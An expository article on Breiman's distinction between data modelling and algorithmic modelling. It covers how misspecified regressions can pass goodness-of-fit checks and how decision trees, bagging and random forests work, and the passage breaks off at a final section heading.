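# Data modelling and algorithmic modelling: Breiman's two cultures, Norvig's extension, and how each one's models fail

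## What Breiman meant by two cultures

The American statistician Leo Breiman (1928–2005) named two ways of drawing conclusions from data, data modelling and algorithmic modelling. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) divided statisticians by how they treat the process that produced their data. Data modellers assume a formula for that process, with chance built in, and use the data to estimate the formula's unknown numbers. Algorithmic modellers treat the process as unknown and choose a procedure by how well it predicts. Breiman thought that nearly all statisticians were data modellers and that this was harming the field. In 2011 the computer scientist Peter Norvig applied the distinction outside statistics, in an argument with the linguist Noam Chomsky.

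### Nature as a box

Breiman asked his readers to picture a box. A set of input variables, x, goes in at one side, and an outcome, y, comes out at the other:

$$y \;\longleftarrow\; \boxed{\text{nature}} \;\longleftarrow\; x$$

In an air pollution forecast, x might be today's temperature, humidity and wind at a few dozen weather stations, and y tomorrow's ozone level. Inside the box, traffic, sunlight and chemistry link x to y, mostly unobserved. Statisticians now usually call the contents of the box the data-generating process, meaning whatever in the world produces the observations.

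Breiman named two goals for analysing such data, prediction and information. Prediction means saying what y will be for a new x, and information means learning how nature connects y to x (for example, which weather readings matter and how much). Statisticians in both cultures want both, but they differ in how they treat the inside of the box. McCormick (2021) also reads Breiman's paper this way in *The "given data" paradigm undermines both cultures*.

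Data modellers fill it in. They assume that every outcome arises from a stated formula,

$$y = f(x, \varepsilon, \theta),$$

where ε is random noise and θ stands for parameters that they estimate from the data. Breiman's examples are linear regression, logistic regression (for yes–no outcomes) and the Cox model (for how long patients survive). The fitted formula then serves both goals: the analyst puts in a new x to get a prediction, and reads the parameters to get information. To check the formula, data modellers run goodness-of-fit tests, which ask whether the observed data are compatible with it. They also look for leftover patterns in the residuals, the gaps between the observed outcomes and the fitted ones. The answer comes out as a yes or a no.

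Algorithmic modellers build a function f(x) to predict the outcome that nature produces from an input x. The function might be a decision tree (a sequence of yes–no questions that ends in a prediction) or a neural network (layers of simple arithmetical units with many adjustable weights). They don't try to describe the natural process that produces the outcome, and they don't claim that the function resembles it. They check the function by measuring how close its predictions are to nature's outcomes for the same x.

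Breiman estimated that 98% of all statisticians belonged to the data modelling culture and 2% to the algorithmic modelling culture, along with many people in other fields. He cited no survey or count, and the figures are a guess. Bradley Efron of Stanford objected, in the discussion printed with the paper, that the prediction culture around Stanford was "a lot bigger than 2%". The textbook chapter *Foundations of Data Science* says that Breiman "surmised" the figures and that the gap has narrowed since 2001, partly because typical datasets have grown from hundreds of cases to millions.

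### The basic vocabulary

A made-up ozone formula is enough to introduce the terms:

$$\text{ozone tomorrow} = b_0 + b_1 \times \text{temperature today} + b_2 \times \text{wind speed today} + \varepsilon$$

The whole formula is a *model*, a simplified stand-in for the box. The *parameters* are the fixed but unknown numbers b₀, b₁ and b₂. The *noise*, ε, is the combined effect of everything unmeasured that influences ozone. A data modeller also has to say how the noise behaves, typically that it follows a bell curve around zero with constant spread. *Fitting* means choosing the parameter values that bring the formula closest to past records, usually by minimising the sum of the squared residuals.

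Algorithmic models have parameters too, often thousands of them, and analysts fit them in much the same sense. But on Breiman's account, a data modeller takes b₁ as an estimate of a real quantity, how much a degree of warmth adds to tomorrow's ozone, while nobody interprets a single weight in a neural network that way. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, complains that Breiman took statistical models to be claims about the mechanism that generated the data, when most good practitioners use them as approximations that describe regularity and variability for a particular purpose.

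A model with enough parameters can fit its data almost perfectly, noise included, and still predict new cases poorly. Analysts therefore fit the model on one part of their records, the *training data*, and keep back the rest, the *test data*. Held-out accuracy is how well the model predicts the test data. When records are scarce, analysts can use cross-validation instead. They leave out a small portion, fit the model on the rest, and predict the omitted cases, then repeat with a different portion each time and average the errors.

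Much of the theory on both sides also assumes that the cases are *independent draws from one distribution* (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.). Independence means that one case carries no information about the next, as with coin tosses, and "one distribution" means that the same odds govern every case. Daily ozone readings fit the assumption poorly because hot days come in runs. Breiman described i.i.d. as the one assumption in the theory of algorithmic modelling, so algorithmic modellers do assume that nature keeps producing cases in the same way.

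In his rejoinder to his critics, Breiman used an analysis from a 1996 book by David Cox and Nanny Wermuth as an example of data modelling. The analysis looked for psychological and socioeconomic factors that might affect glucose control, using seven variables for each of 68 diabetes patients from a pilot study in Mainz. Cox and Wermuth fitted several linear regressions and inspected the residual plots. Their formula accounted for about a third of the variation in the outcome, which they considered reasonably large for the field. They did not compute how well it would predict a new patient's outcome.

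Breiman's work for the US Environmental Protection Agency in the mid-1970s shows the other approach. The agency wanted to detect chlorine in compounds without paying a chemist to study each one's mass spectrum, a record of the weights of the fragments into which a compound breaks. Breiman had the spectra and known structures of 30,000 compounds. He set 5,000 aside at random and used the other 25,000 to build a decision tree from 1,500 yes–no questions. The tree was 95% accurate both on compounds with chlorine and on compounds without it. The questions came from research into the marks that chlorine leaves in a spectrum, but nobody had to specify a probability distribution for spectra.

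### From probability theory to consulting and back

Breiman took his doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley in 1954 and won tenure at UCLA as a probabilist. The Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem, a basic result of information theory, is partly named after him. He resigned after he "got tired of doing theory", as he told his student and collaborator Cutler (2010, *Remembering Leo Breiman*). *Selected Recollections of My Relationship with Leo Breiman* (Stone, 2010) dates his departure to 1967. He wrote a textbook on probability and then spent 13 years as a consultant, with no formal training in statistics.

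Breiman's clients wanted to know, for example, what had caused a freeway traffic breakdown or which class of submarine had produced a sonar return. One early job was to classify ships by type using the peaks in their radar profiles. The number of peaks changed with the ship's angle, so the observations did not share the fixed list of variables that standard methods require. Cutler reports that Breiman came up with the classification tree after spending a long time just thinking about this problem.

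In the late 1970s Breiman described the method to a friend from the Berkeley statistics department, who first asked, "What's the model for the data?" Breiman joined that department in 1980 and began reading its journals. He wrote that every article in the *Annals of Statistics* started with some version of "Assume that the data are generated by the following model". His own work over the previous 13 years had been nothing like this. In 1992 he went to his first NIPS, a conference on neural networks, expecting hype, but the test results persuaded him. The 2001 paper contrasts his consulting experience and the successes of machine learning with the habits of the journals, and draws three lessons, about the multiplicity of good models, simplicity and high-dimensional data.

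Breiman knew his paper was a polemic. His Berkeley colleague Bickel came to think that Breiman took extreme positions in public partly to provoke clear rebuttals, and held much subtler views in private (*Leo Breiman*, 2010). Even in print, Breiman said he was not against data models as such, and that the best solution to a problem might be a data model, an algorithmic model or a combination.

His subtitle, *The Two Cultures*, is also the title of a 1959 Cambridge lecture by the scientist and novelist C. P. Snow, who argued that the divide between the sciences and the humanities was damaging society. Breiman never mentions Snow, but readers make the connection. *Statistical modeling* (Christensen, 2021), a set of Oslo seminar slides on the paper, begins with a quotation from the lecture. Emanuel Parzen, another of the paper's discussants, objected that statistics has many cultures. Breiman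 replied that he liked his own division because it was clear-cut: "are you modeling the inside of the box or not?"

### Distinctions that resemble it

That question helps to separate Breiman's distinction from four others that people often mistake for it.

Frequentists and Bayesians disagree about what to treat as random. A frequentist regards the parameter θ as fixed and asks how an estimate of it would vary over repeated samples. A Bayesian gives θ itself a probability distribution and updates it as data arrive. Both can start from an assumed formula for y, so Breiman counted Bayesians as data modellers. In *Remembering Leo Breiman* (2010), Olshen, who wrote the standard book on classification trees with Breiman, was surprised to see such different kinds of inference lumped together. Breiman also arguably misjudged the Bayesians. According to *Reflections on Breiman's Two Cultures of Statistical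 Modeling*, Bayesian inference can work as regularized prediction, which discourages extreme parameter values, and does not need the fitted model to be true. A Bayesian who works this way and judges the result by its forecasts is on the algorithmic side, despite Breiman's classification.

Data models are often short formulas and algorithmic models often sprawl, but a data model can be complex and an algorithmic model can be simple. In their 1964 study of the *Federalist* papers, some of which were disputed between Alexander Hamilton and James Madison, Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used a data model with 660 parameters, by Kass's count. It assumed a probability distribution for how often each man used each of 165 words. Breiman's ozone project for the Environmental Protection Agency used linear regression, a traditional formula, on more than 450 weather variables. It was algorithmic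 modelling because he fitted the regression on five years of records and judged it by its predictions for the next two. The project failed, with too many false alarms. *The Two Cultures, and a Predictive Workflow*, course notes from the University of Toronto, also includes linear and logistic regression among the predictive methods.

Both of Breiman's cultures aim to predict outcomes and to learn how they are related to the inputs. Olshen describes using data models to predict. He and two colleagues fitted standard formulas for waiting times to 42,648 discharges of patients treated for substance abuse at US veterans' hospitals, checked the fit, and used the formulas to predict readmission. Breiman used random forests, which pool the votes of many randomized decision trees, to find out which variables mattered in hepatitis. Because Breiman writes so much about prediction, his distinction is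 most easily confused with the one between explanation and prediction. In 2010 the statistician Galit Shmueli separated models that aim to find causal effects from models that aim to forecast accurately. *Keeping the Science in Data Science* (Jensen, Torabi and colleagues, 2025) sets her distinction beside Breiman's and associates data modelling with science and algorithmic modelling with data, although Breiman did not divide the cultures by aim. Kass thinks that "algorithmic modelling" combines an algorithmic approach to analysis with the practice of assessing models by their predictions, and that it is useful to consider the two separately.

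The word "generative" has two meanings. In 2017 the statistician David Donoho relabelled data modelling "generative modeling", meaning that the analyst proposes a stochastic model that could have generated the data. The label has passed into teaching material such as *Classical statistics vs. machine learning*. In machine learning, a generative classifier models how each class produces its inputs, p(x | y), and then works back to the class by Bayes' rule, while a discriminative classifier models p(y | x) directly. Logistic regression is therefore generative in Donoho's sense but discriminative in the machine-learning sense. Linear discriminant analysis is generative in the machine-learning sense because it assumes that the inputs in each class follow a multivariate bell curve. Yet Bruce Hoadley, of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, reported in his comment on Breiman's paper that running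 it on hundreds of yes–no variables, which cannot follow such a curve, could produce what he called a great algorithmic model.

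## How data modelling works, and how a wrong model can pass its tests

Breiman made his case against data modelling mostly with linear regression, the simplest data model in wide use. An analyst who runs a regression assumes a formula, estimates its coefficients, works out how uncertain the estimates are, tests them, checks the residuals and interprets the result. Some of these steps work on any data, but others give the right answer only if the formula is true.

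### The regression procedure

The analyst begins by assuming that nature produces each outcome independently from

$$y = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_Mx_M + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Here M is the number of inputs, and the expression on the right is the usual assumption that the noise follows a bell curve with spread σ. The analyst also assumes that the average outcome is a straight-line function of the inputs.

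Next the analyst fits the coefficients by minimising the sum of the squared residuals, a method called least squares. With a single input, the estimated slope is

$$\hat b_1 = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}$$

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. This is only arithmetic, and it gives an answer for any data, including data from a process with no straight line in it.

The analyst then needs the standard error, the typical amount by which the estimated slope would vary from one sample to another. The textbook formula is

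$$SE(\hat b_1) = \frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}}$$

where σ̂ is roughly the typical size of a residual. From here on the assumptions matter. If the true relation is curved, or if the noise is larger for some cases than for others, this formula can come out too large or too small.

To test whether an input matters, the analyst divides its estimated coefficient by the standard error to get a ratio called t. If the true coefficient were zero and all the assumptions held, t would fall outside the range from −2 to 2 in only about 5% of samples. Analysts therefore call a coefficient with t outside this range "significant at the 5% level". If the standard error is wrong, t is also wrong, and the test can give the wrong result.

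To check the residuals, the analyst plots them against the fitted values and against each input. If the formula is correct, the points form a band with no pattern. A bend suggests a curved relation, and a fan shape suggests uneven noise. The analyst may add a formal goodness-of-fit test.

The assumption matters most for interpretation. If the formula is true, b₁ is a fact about nature, the amount by which the average outcome rises when x₁ goes up by one unit and the other inputs stay the same. If the true relation is curved, no single number has that meaning, because the effect of one more unit of x₁ depends on the values of the inputs.

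### What least squares estimates when the line is wrong

Least squares still estimates something in that case. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations I*, define it as the best linear approximation, the straight line with the smallest average squared error over the whole population that supplies the cases. They split every outcome into three parts:

$$y = (b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_Mx_M) + \eta(x) + \varepsilon$$

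The nonlinearity η(x) is the gap between the best line and the true average outcome at x. An analyst who trusts the model assumes η is zero everywhere.

The best line can depend on where the cases lie. Suppose that y equals x² exactly, with no noise. A researcher with many cases spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1 will find a slope of 1, while a colleague whose cases are spread evenly between 1 and 2 will find a slope of 3. The slopes differ only because the inputs do. Buja and colleagues prove that, for a given true relation, the best line changes with the distribution of the inputs if and only if the relation is non-linear. Their sequel, *Models as Approximations II* (2016), defines a model as misspecified if its best-fitting parameters depend on the distribution of the inputs.

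Two studies can therefore use the same variables and the same formula, report different coefficients, and both be right about their own populations. If there is only one input, a reader can spot the cause by comparing its range in the two studies. Buja and colleagues think the cause becomes virtually impossible to diagnose when there are a dozen inputs and the papers only summarise each one separately.

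The x² example also shows that a straight line can pass every check on a narrow range of inputs and still be badly wrong on a wide one. Between 0 and 1, the best line misses the curve by at most 1/6. The best line for a range a tenth as wide misses by at most 1/600, which almost any realistic noise would hide.

The curvature can also make the textbook standard errors wrong. Because the best line depends on which inputs are sampled, the fitted slope varies from sample to sample even when there is no noise. The textbook formula treats the line's misses as random noise, evenly spread over all the cases, so it can give the wrong size for this variation. In 1980 Halbert White published the "sandwich" estimator, which is correct in large samples even if the relation is curved and the noise uneven. Buja and colleagues compared the two on 505 census tracts in Los Angeles, with homelessness as the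 outcome and income, vacancy, ethnic makeup and building use as inputs. For the percentage of industrial buildings, t was 2.8 with the textbook formula and 1.5 with White's. For commercial buildings it fell from 2.7 to 1.9, while for median income it moved further from zero, from −1.0 to −1.7. An analyst using the textbook formula would have reported both building effects as significant, though neither is with White's.

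### Breiman's charge

According to Breiman, applied statisticians believe that by imagination and by looking at the data, they can invent a reasonably good family of formulas for a complex natural mechanism. They then estimate the parameters and draw conclusions. But these conclusions are about the model's mechanism, and they may be wrong about nature if the model resembles it poorly. Statisticians therefore need to check the resemblance, but Breiman argued that they either skipped the check or used checks too weak to catch a bad model.

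Breiman called the middle part of this argument truisms, and his critics did not dispute it. They disagreed with him about how literally statisticians believe their models and whether a model has to resemble nature's mechanism to be useful.

Breiman's ozone project is weaker evidence for the charge than it may seem. In the 1960s and 1970s Los Angeles issued smog alerts in the morning, and the Environmental Protection Agency wanted 12 hours' notice. Weekday traffic varied by only a few percent, so the next day's ozone depended mainly on the weather. Breiman ran large linear regressions on the weather variables, dropped the less useful ones, added squares and products of the rest, and pruned again. Testing on two held-out years showed that the model failed, which is an argument for held-out data. But the failure doesn't show that a more flexible method would have succeeded. Breiman never made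 that comparison, and he regretted that he could not go back to the problem with newer tools.

Some decades before 2001, a well-known university statistician used a regression to study whether the university discriminated against women in faculty pay. The data came from all the personnel files, and the regression related salary to gender and 25 variables describing academic performance. The gender coefficient was significant at the 5% level, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman complained that the only evidence of fit in such studies was usually R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the formula accounts for. He also asked whether the files could answer the question at all, and what a significance test means when the sample is the entire population.

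Breiman did not name the study or show that its conclusion was false, but an invented case shows how it could have been false. Suppose a university pays everyone 50,000 dollars plus 10,000 dollars times the square of a research score, and gender plays no part. The women's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the men's between 0 and 2. An analyst with data on 200 men and 200 women fits a straight line in the score, plus a term for gender. The regression will show men earning about 1,000 dollars more than women with the same score. This difference will normally be significant on the usual t-test, and R² will be about 0.92. The apparent discrimination arises because a straight line cannot fit the curved relationship between score and pay. A plot of residuals against the score would reveal the error here, but the real study had 25 such variables.

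### Why the checks miss so much

Breiman simulated a regression problem with seven inputs and a controlled amount of non-linearity. Standard goodness-of-fit tests did not reject the linear model until the non-linearity was extreme. He gave no sample size and did not name the tests, so the result is hard to evaluate on its own, but the theory behind it is much firmer.

A formula can be wrong in many ways at once. With seven inputs, the true relation may bend in any of the seven, and any of the 21 pairs may interact, so there are 28 possible departures of the simplest kind. With 25 inputs there are 325. Statisticians call each kind of departure a *direction*, and a test's *power* in a direction is the probability that it rejects the model when the model is wrong in that way. An analyst who suspects a bend in x₁ can add x₁² to the formula and test its coefficient, and this test has good power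 against that bend. An *omnibus* test checks for departures in every direction at once.

Breiman relied on a manuscript later published as *Tailor-made tests for goodness of fit to semiparametric hypotheses* (Bickel, Ritov and Stoker, 2006). Bickel, Ritov and Stoker sort omnibus tests into two types by their power against small departures from the model that shrink like 1/√n as the number of cases n grows. The Kolmogorov test, which compares the observed cumulative distribution with the assumed one, has some power against such departures in every direction. In practice, nearly all of that power is concentrated in a few directions, chiefly a surplus or shortage of cases in the lower half of the distribution. The chi-square test sorts the cases into cells and compares the counts with the expected ones. If the number of cells grows with the data, its power is about equal in all directions, but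 it has practically none against departures this small.

Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, had proved that no cleverer test can escape this. Let α be the test's false-alarm rate and πᵢ its power against a departure of size at most K in direction i. For directions at right angles to one another,

$$\sum_i (\pi_i - \alpha)^2 \;\le\; \alpha(1-\alpha)\left(e^{K^2}-1\right)$$

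The right-hand side sets a fixed limit that all directions share. When α = 5% and K = 2, that limit is about 2.5. At this size of departure, the best two-sided test aimed at one known direction succeeds about 52% of the time. A test with equal power in 28 directions can have at most 35% power in each, and one with equal power in 325 directions can have at most 14%. The limit does not depend on the sample size, because the theorem measures departures relative to what a sample of that size can reveal. A larger sample does help detect a departure of fixed size.

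Strictly, the theorem is about directions of departure from the model rather than inputs, and Janssen's examples have a single variable. Extra inputs make the problem worse because they add directions that the analyst has reason to worry about. Bradic and Zhu (2021), in *Comments on Leo Breiman's paper "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures"*, write that such work broke the illusion that model fitting was succeeding. Bickel and colleagues recommend choosing the few departures that matter for the scientific problem, giving the test most of its power against those, and reserving a little for large departures elsewhere.

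Breiman reports that William Cleveland, who helped to found residual analysis, conceded at a Berkeley seminar in 1993 that the method no longer reveals a poor fit beyond four or five dimensions. Buja and colleagues add, citing a 1996 result by Enno Mammen, that in a model with many inputs the residuals tend to look as the model assumes, for example bell-shaped, whatever the true noise is like. Roughly speaking, this happens because each residual combines the noise of many cases, and such combinations tend towards a bell curve. Breiman and Buja's group both stress that the standard tests and diagnostics are no longer valid once the data have guided the choice of terms, so the analyst cannot simply repair the formula and check again.

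Since 2001 statisticians have built better tests, partly by borrowing from the algorithmic side. If a formula is right, its residuals are noise that nothing can predict. *Goodness of fit tests for high-dimensional linear models* (2015), by Rajen Shah and Peter Bühlmann, turns this into a test in which the analyst fits any prediction method to the residuals and checks whether it predicts them better than it would by chance. In *Goodness-of-fit testing in high-dimensional generalized linear models* (2019), Janková and colleagues used a random forest as the prediction method on simulated logistic regressions with 10 inputs and 300 cases. In most scenarios their test had significantly more power than the established ones, including the widely used Hosmer–Lemeshow tests.

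These tests, too, detect some kinds of error better than others, so a wrong model can fail one reasonable test and pass another. *Shrinkage invalidates the Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (2026) compares two tests on the same simulated datasets, in which the true relation was curved in individual inputs. A residual-prediction test rejected the wrong model in 71% of the datasets at one strength of curvature and in all of them at a greater strength. A test of whether the predicted risks match the observed frequencies rejected it in 5.5% to 9%, hardly more than the false-alarm rate. The two tests did equally well on a cubic departure.

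A test that rejects a model can mislead as well. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), on models in physics, points out that a discrepancy a test detects may have little effect on the quantity the physicist wants to measure. A yes-or-no test doesn't show how much a misfit matters, because that depends on how the model is used.

### What the critics said models are for

David Cox, who devised the Cox model, called Breiman's picture of statistics a caricature, though one with enough truth in it to provoke thought. He agreed with Breiman about omnibus tests: "Unfocused tests of model adequacy are rarely helpful." But he denied that a model's value rests mainly on its fit. He wanted to start from a scientific question and use the model to put it into a form that can be answered with data. In their 1996 book, he and Wermuth had said that a model should connect with background knowledge, give some indication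 of a process that could have generated the data, have parameters with clear meanings in the subject, describe the haphazard variation well enough to assess precision, and fit adequately. He thought even a false hypothesis could be useful, and cited cases in biology where one led to important progress. He also thought that prediction under changed conditions needs some understanding of the process.

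This is a good defence of using models to frame questions, but it does little to defend the salary regression, whose conclusion was the coefficient itself. A wrong estimate is easier to believe when the parameter has a clear subject-matter meaning, such as the pay gap between men and women with equal records.

Cox and Breiman also disagreed about what counted as mainstream statistics. Cox meant careful analysts who treat formal inference as a guide and explore the data as they go. Breiman replied that people who run standard software packages outnumber them by at least 100 to 1.

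Efron's comment suggests that the charge applies less to well-designed experiments. He wrote that traditional theory needs a reasonably strong signal and many cases for each unknown parameter, and that statisticians secure these conditions through good experimental design. In a randomised trial with two groups, regressing the outcome on the treatment just gives the difference between the two groups' averages, so the model can't go wrong by fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. Breiman's examples are mostly observational, with anywhere from six inputs to thousands.

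Efron also thought that prediction alone is only occasionally enough. The post office is happy with any method that reads addresses correctly, but most statistical surveys are done to find causes. Breiman answered that if a model predicts barely better than a baseline, such as guessing that every patient survives, nobody should put much faith in the causes it identifies. This seems right, and data modellers can easily compare their models with a baseline, because any fitted formula can make predictions.

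Kass, who thinks good practitioners use models only as approximations, calls Breiman's standard "unrealizable". Literal chance mechanisms exist only in a few settings, such as random sampling and quantum physics. Elsewhere the analyst applies an idealised model to messy data and has to find out how far the conclusions still hold. Kass's colleague Valérie Ventura tells doctoral students to find out what it takes to "break" the model.

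Kass's example is Mosteller and Wallace's study of the *Federalist* papers. Their main model assumed that an author's rates of using different words were independent, which they knew to be false. They examined how much this could affect the result, whether a few words dominated it, whether the data contained errors, and whether simpler methods without their distributional assumptions agreed. They also gave two pages to the possibility of fraud. They concluded that Madison wrote all 12 disputed papers, with decisive evidence for 10 and strong evidence for the other two. Their analysis did not require the model to be true, but the checks filled a book, and Kass concedes that not every study can be so thorough.

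In *Reflections on Breiman's Two Cultures of Statistical Modeling*, Andrew Gelman objects that a Bayesian model can serve as regularised prediction without being true. He gives the example of a prominent coronavirus analysis that pooled several calibration studies of a test as if they were one. He and a colleague instead used a hierarchical model, which lets the studies differ but moves their estimates towards one another. They did not think the model was perfect. Gelman uses model checking to find where in the data a model fails, so that the analyst can improve it. This answers the accusation of believing in the model, but the checks still have low power, and a Bayesian who looks for misfit in many directions has the same trouble finding it.

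### Which practices the charge still hits

Breiman himself accepted data models where the science is known well enough to determine the formula except for its parameters, and where policymakers must decide with little data. Commentators on his paper added randomised experiments with simple comparisons, and models that the analyst has seriously tried to prove wrong.

An analyst can also use regression without claiming that the true relationship is linear. *Assumption Lean Regression* (Berk, Buja and colleagues, 2018) treats the fitted line as an approximation to an unknown curve. The coefficients then describe the best line for a stated population, and White's standard errors are valid for them, but a coefficient no longer measures what one more unit of an input does. Berk and colleagues complain that analysts often recite George Box's maxim that all models are wrong and then carry on as if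 their results were useful anyway.

*Regression assumptions in clinical psychology research practice* (Ernst and Albers, 2017) reviewed twelve clinical psychology journals and found that 92% of the papers using linear regression were unclear about their assumption checks. In 4% of the papers, the researchers wrongly believed that the variables themselves, rather than the errors, had to be normally distributed. Researchers who reported their checks unclearly may still have done them, but readers have no grounds for trusting their coefficients.

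The habit of starting from a model instead of a problem has also survived. The Cambridge statistician Qingyuan Zhao advises members of the university at a free statistics clinic. In a commentary for the 2021 reprinting of Breiman's paper, he writes that clients typically ask how to fit a particular model to their dataset. When he asks why, they often say that a supervisor or collaborator gave them the data and told them to use that model. If he suggests a better one, they are rarely interested, usually because no ready-made software exists for it.

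Zhao also gives a case in which a model's result depended mostly on an assumption. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers fitted epidemic models with more parameters than the data could determine, and made rough guesses for the rest. An Oxford group assumed that only 0.1% of the population was at risk of severe disease, and their model then implied that half of the United Kingdom might already have had the virus by 19 March 2020. Data from China and Italy already pointed to a fatality rate well above 0.1%, and the fatality rate cannot exceed the rate of severe disease. A goodness-of-fit test on the British data would not have exposed the error, since few severe cases could mean either a mild virus that had spread widely or a dangerous one that had not.

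## How algorithmic modelling works, and what a test score establishes

Breiman's own methods of algorithmic modelling built on one another in turn, from the decision tree to bagging to the random forest.

### How a decision tree splits

*An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning Using the RPART Routines* (Therneau and Atkinson, 2019) describes a tree built from Stanford data on 168 people in cardiac arrest, 24 of whom paramedics revived. The tree was meant to predict which patients could be revived on the spot, using 14 variables known at about the time the paramedics arrived.

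The algorithm finds the best way to divide the patients into two groups using each variable, then keeps the best of these divisions. Here it divided them by initial heart rhythm. Paramedics revived 22 of the 35 patients with fast or chaotic rhythms that a shock can sometimes correct, and only 2 of the other 133.

To compare divisions, the algorithm needs a measure of how mixed a group is. A common choice is the Gini index, which for two outcomes is

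$$G = 2p(1-p)$$

where p is the share of the group with one of the outcomes. G is 0 when everyone in the group has the same outcome and 0.5 when the group is evenly mixed. For all 168 patients it is 0.245. After the split it is 0.467 in the group of 35 and 0.030 in the group of 133, which averages 0.121 when weighted by size. The split therefore halves the impurity.

The algorithm then repeated the process on each group separately. It split the 35 patients by whether they improved after defibrillation. Paramedics revived 20 of the 25 who did and 2 of the 10 who did not. It split the 133 by whether they improved after drugs. Paramedics revived 2 of the 33 who did and none of the 100 who did not. This second split changes no predictions, since "not revived" is the better guess on both sides. It would be no improvement if the algorithm only counted mistakes, but it lowers the Gini index slightly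 and identifies for the doctors 100 patients whom nobody could revive on site.

If nothing stops it, the algorithm keeps splitting until the groups are tiny, and the later splits mostly fit noise. The analyst therefore prunes the tree, choosing the version that minimises

$$R(T) + \alpha|T|$$

where R(T) is the share of patients misclassified, |T| is the number of final groups, and α is a penalty chosen by cross-validation. Pruning cut the Stanford tree from ten final groups to four, and 11 of the 14 variables dropped out. The pruned tree misclassifies 9 of the 168 patients, while guessing "not revived" every time would misclassify 24. The 9 is probably too flattering, because these are the patients the tree was fitted to.

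In the chlorine project, Breiman first tried linear and quadratic discriminant analysis, which need the same list of variables for every case. Mass spectra do not meet this requirement because their length varies with the compound's molecular weight, which ranged from 30 to more than 10,000. Yes–no questions can be applied to a spectrum of any length. For instance, chlorine has two common isotopes, so a fragment with one chlorine atom produces a pair of peaks two mass units apart, and one question can be whether the spectrum contains such a pair. Breiman used this kind of chemical knowledge to write the questions, and the algorithm built a decision tree by choosing which to use and in what order. The tree's accuracy therefore depended a good deal on knowledge of chemistry.

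### Bagging

Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. They are unstable, because changing a few cases in the training data can change the first split and every split below it.

Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, made use of this instability. "Bagging" is short for bootstrap aggregating. The analyst draws N cases at random with replacement from the N training cases, so some cases appear more than once and about 37% do not appear. The analyst grows a tree on this sample, then repeats the process, typically 25 or 50 times. To predict a number for a new case, the analyst averages the trees' predictions, and to predict a class, takes the most common prediction.

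Averaging helps because it removes the part of the error that comes from the luck of the sample. Let φ be the prediction of a tree grown on one random training set, and φ_A the average of such predictions over all possible training sets. For a case with outcome y,

$$E\left[(y-\varphi)^2\right] = (y-\varphi_A)^2 + E\left[(\varphi-\varphi_A)^2\right]$$

The left side is the average squared error of a single tree. The last term measures how much the trees differ from one another, and averaging their predictions removes it from the error. Averaging therefore reduces error more for unstable methods. But the analyst has only one training set, and resampling it is an imperfect substitute for collecting new ones. For stable methods, such as a regression that uses all the variables, bagging can make predictions slightly worse.

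Voting can also reduce accuracy. Suppose that 90% of the cases with certain inputs belong to class 1, and that each tree predicts class 1 for them 60% of the time. A single tree is right 58% of the time, while the majority vote of many trees is right 90% of the time. If each tree predicts class 1 only 40% of the time, a single tree is right 42% of the time and the majority vote only 10%.

On the data sets Breiman tried, bagging cut the classification error of a single tree by between 6% and 77%. One data set was simulated, so he knew no method could get below 14% error. A single tree had 29.1% error and bagged trees had 19.3%, so bagging removed about two-thirds of the avoidable error.

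### Random forests and out-of-bag error

Bagged trees tend to be similar, which limits the gain from averaging them. If one variable predicts the outcome much better than the rest, almost every tree will split on it first. Breiman's *Random Forests* (2001) added a second source of randomness by letting each split choose only from a few variables picked at random. One of his rules would offer 4 variables out of 14, so in the cardiac arrest data, heart rhythm would be available for the first split in only two trees out of seven on average. He did not prune the trees.

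Breiman proved that the error of a forest is at most

$$\frac{\bar\rho\,(1-s^2)}{s^2}$$

Here s is the strength of the trees, the average gap between the share of votes for the right class and the share for the most popular wrong one. The term ρ̄ measures how strongly the trees' errors are correlated. A good forest needs strong trees whose errors are only weakly correlated.

Breiman tested the idea on simulated data with ten classes and 1,000 inputs, each carrying very little information. With one random input offered at each split, the average tree was wrong 80% of the time, compared with 90% for pure guessing, but the forest's error was only 10.7%. With 25 inputs offered, the average tree's error was 60% and the forest's was 2.8%. The lowest possible error was 1.0%. With 25 inputs, the formula guarantees only that the forest's error is below about 76%. Breiman expected this bound to be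 loose, and the formula is useful for showing what affects the error but not for estimating it. He also proved that the error approaches a limit as the number of trees grows, so adding trees does not cause overfitting.

Resampling also lets the analyst estimate a forest's error from the training cases. Each tree's sample leaves out about a third of them, so the analyst can classify each case by a majority vote of only the trees that were not trained on it (about 37 in a forest of 100). The out-of-bag error is the share of cases misclassified this way. Because fewer trees vote on each case, it slightly overstates the full forest's error unless the forest is large enough for the error to have levelled off. Breiman cited evidence that this estimate is as accurate as one from a test set the size of the training set, and concluded that analysts no longer need to set cases aside.

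That conclusion depends on the cases being independent. If a hospital's file contains two scans of the same patient, one can be in a tree's sample while the other is out-of-bag, and the tree may get the second scan right only because it was trained on the same patient.

Breiman compared forests with single trees on ten data sets. On the five smaller ones he held out a random 10% of the cases, measured the error, and averaged over 100 repetitions. The error fell from 5.9% to 2.9% on breast cancer data and from 30.4% to 22.0% on types of glass, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes. The five larger sets came with their own test cases:

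| Data set | Test cases | Single tree, error | Random forest, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 5,000 | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Satellite images | 2,000 | 14.8% | 8.6% |
| Space shuttle | 14,500 | 0.062% | 0.007% |
| DNA | 1,186 | 6.2% | 3.9% |
| Handwritten ZIP codes | 2,007 | 17.1% | 6.2% |

On the shuttle data, the difference is between nine mistakes and one. An earlier project had run 18 classifiers, including neural networks and discriminant analysis, on the first four sets, and the forest beat all of them on each. On the ZIP codes, a neural network designed for the task did better than the forest, with an error rate of 5.1%. Breiman gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, because the votes of 100 trees are very hard to follow.

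### What the test set guarantees

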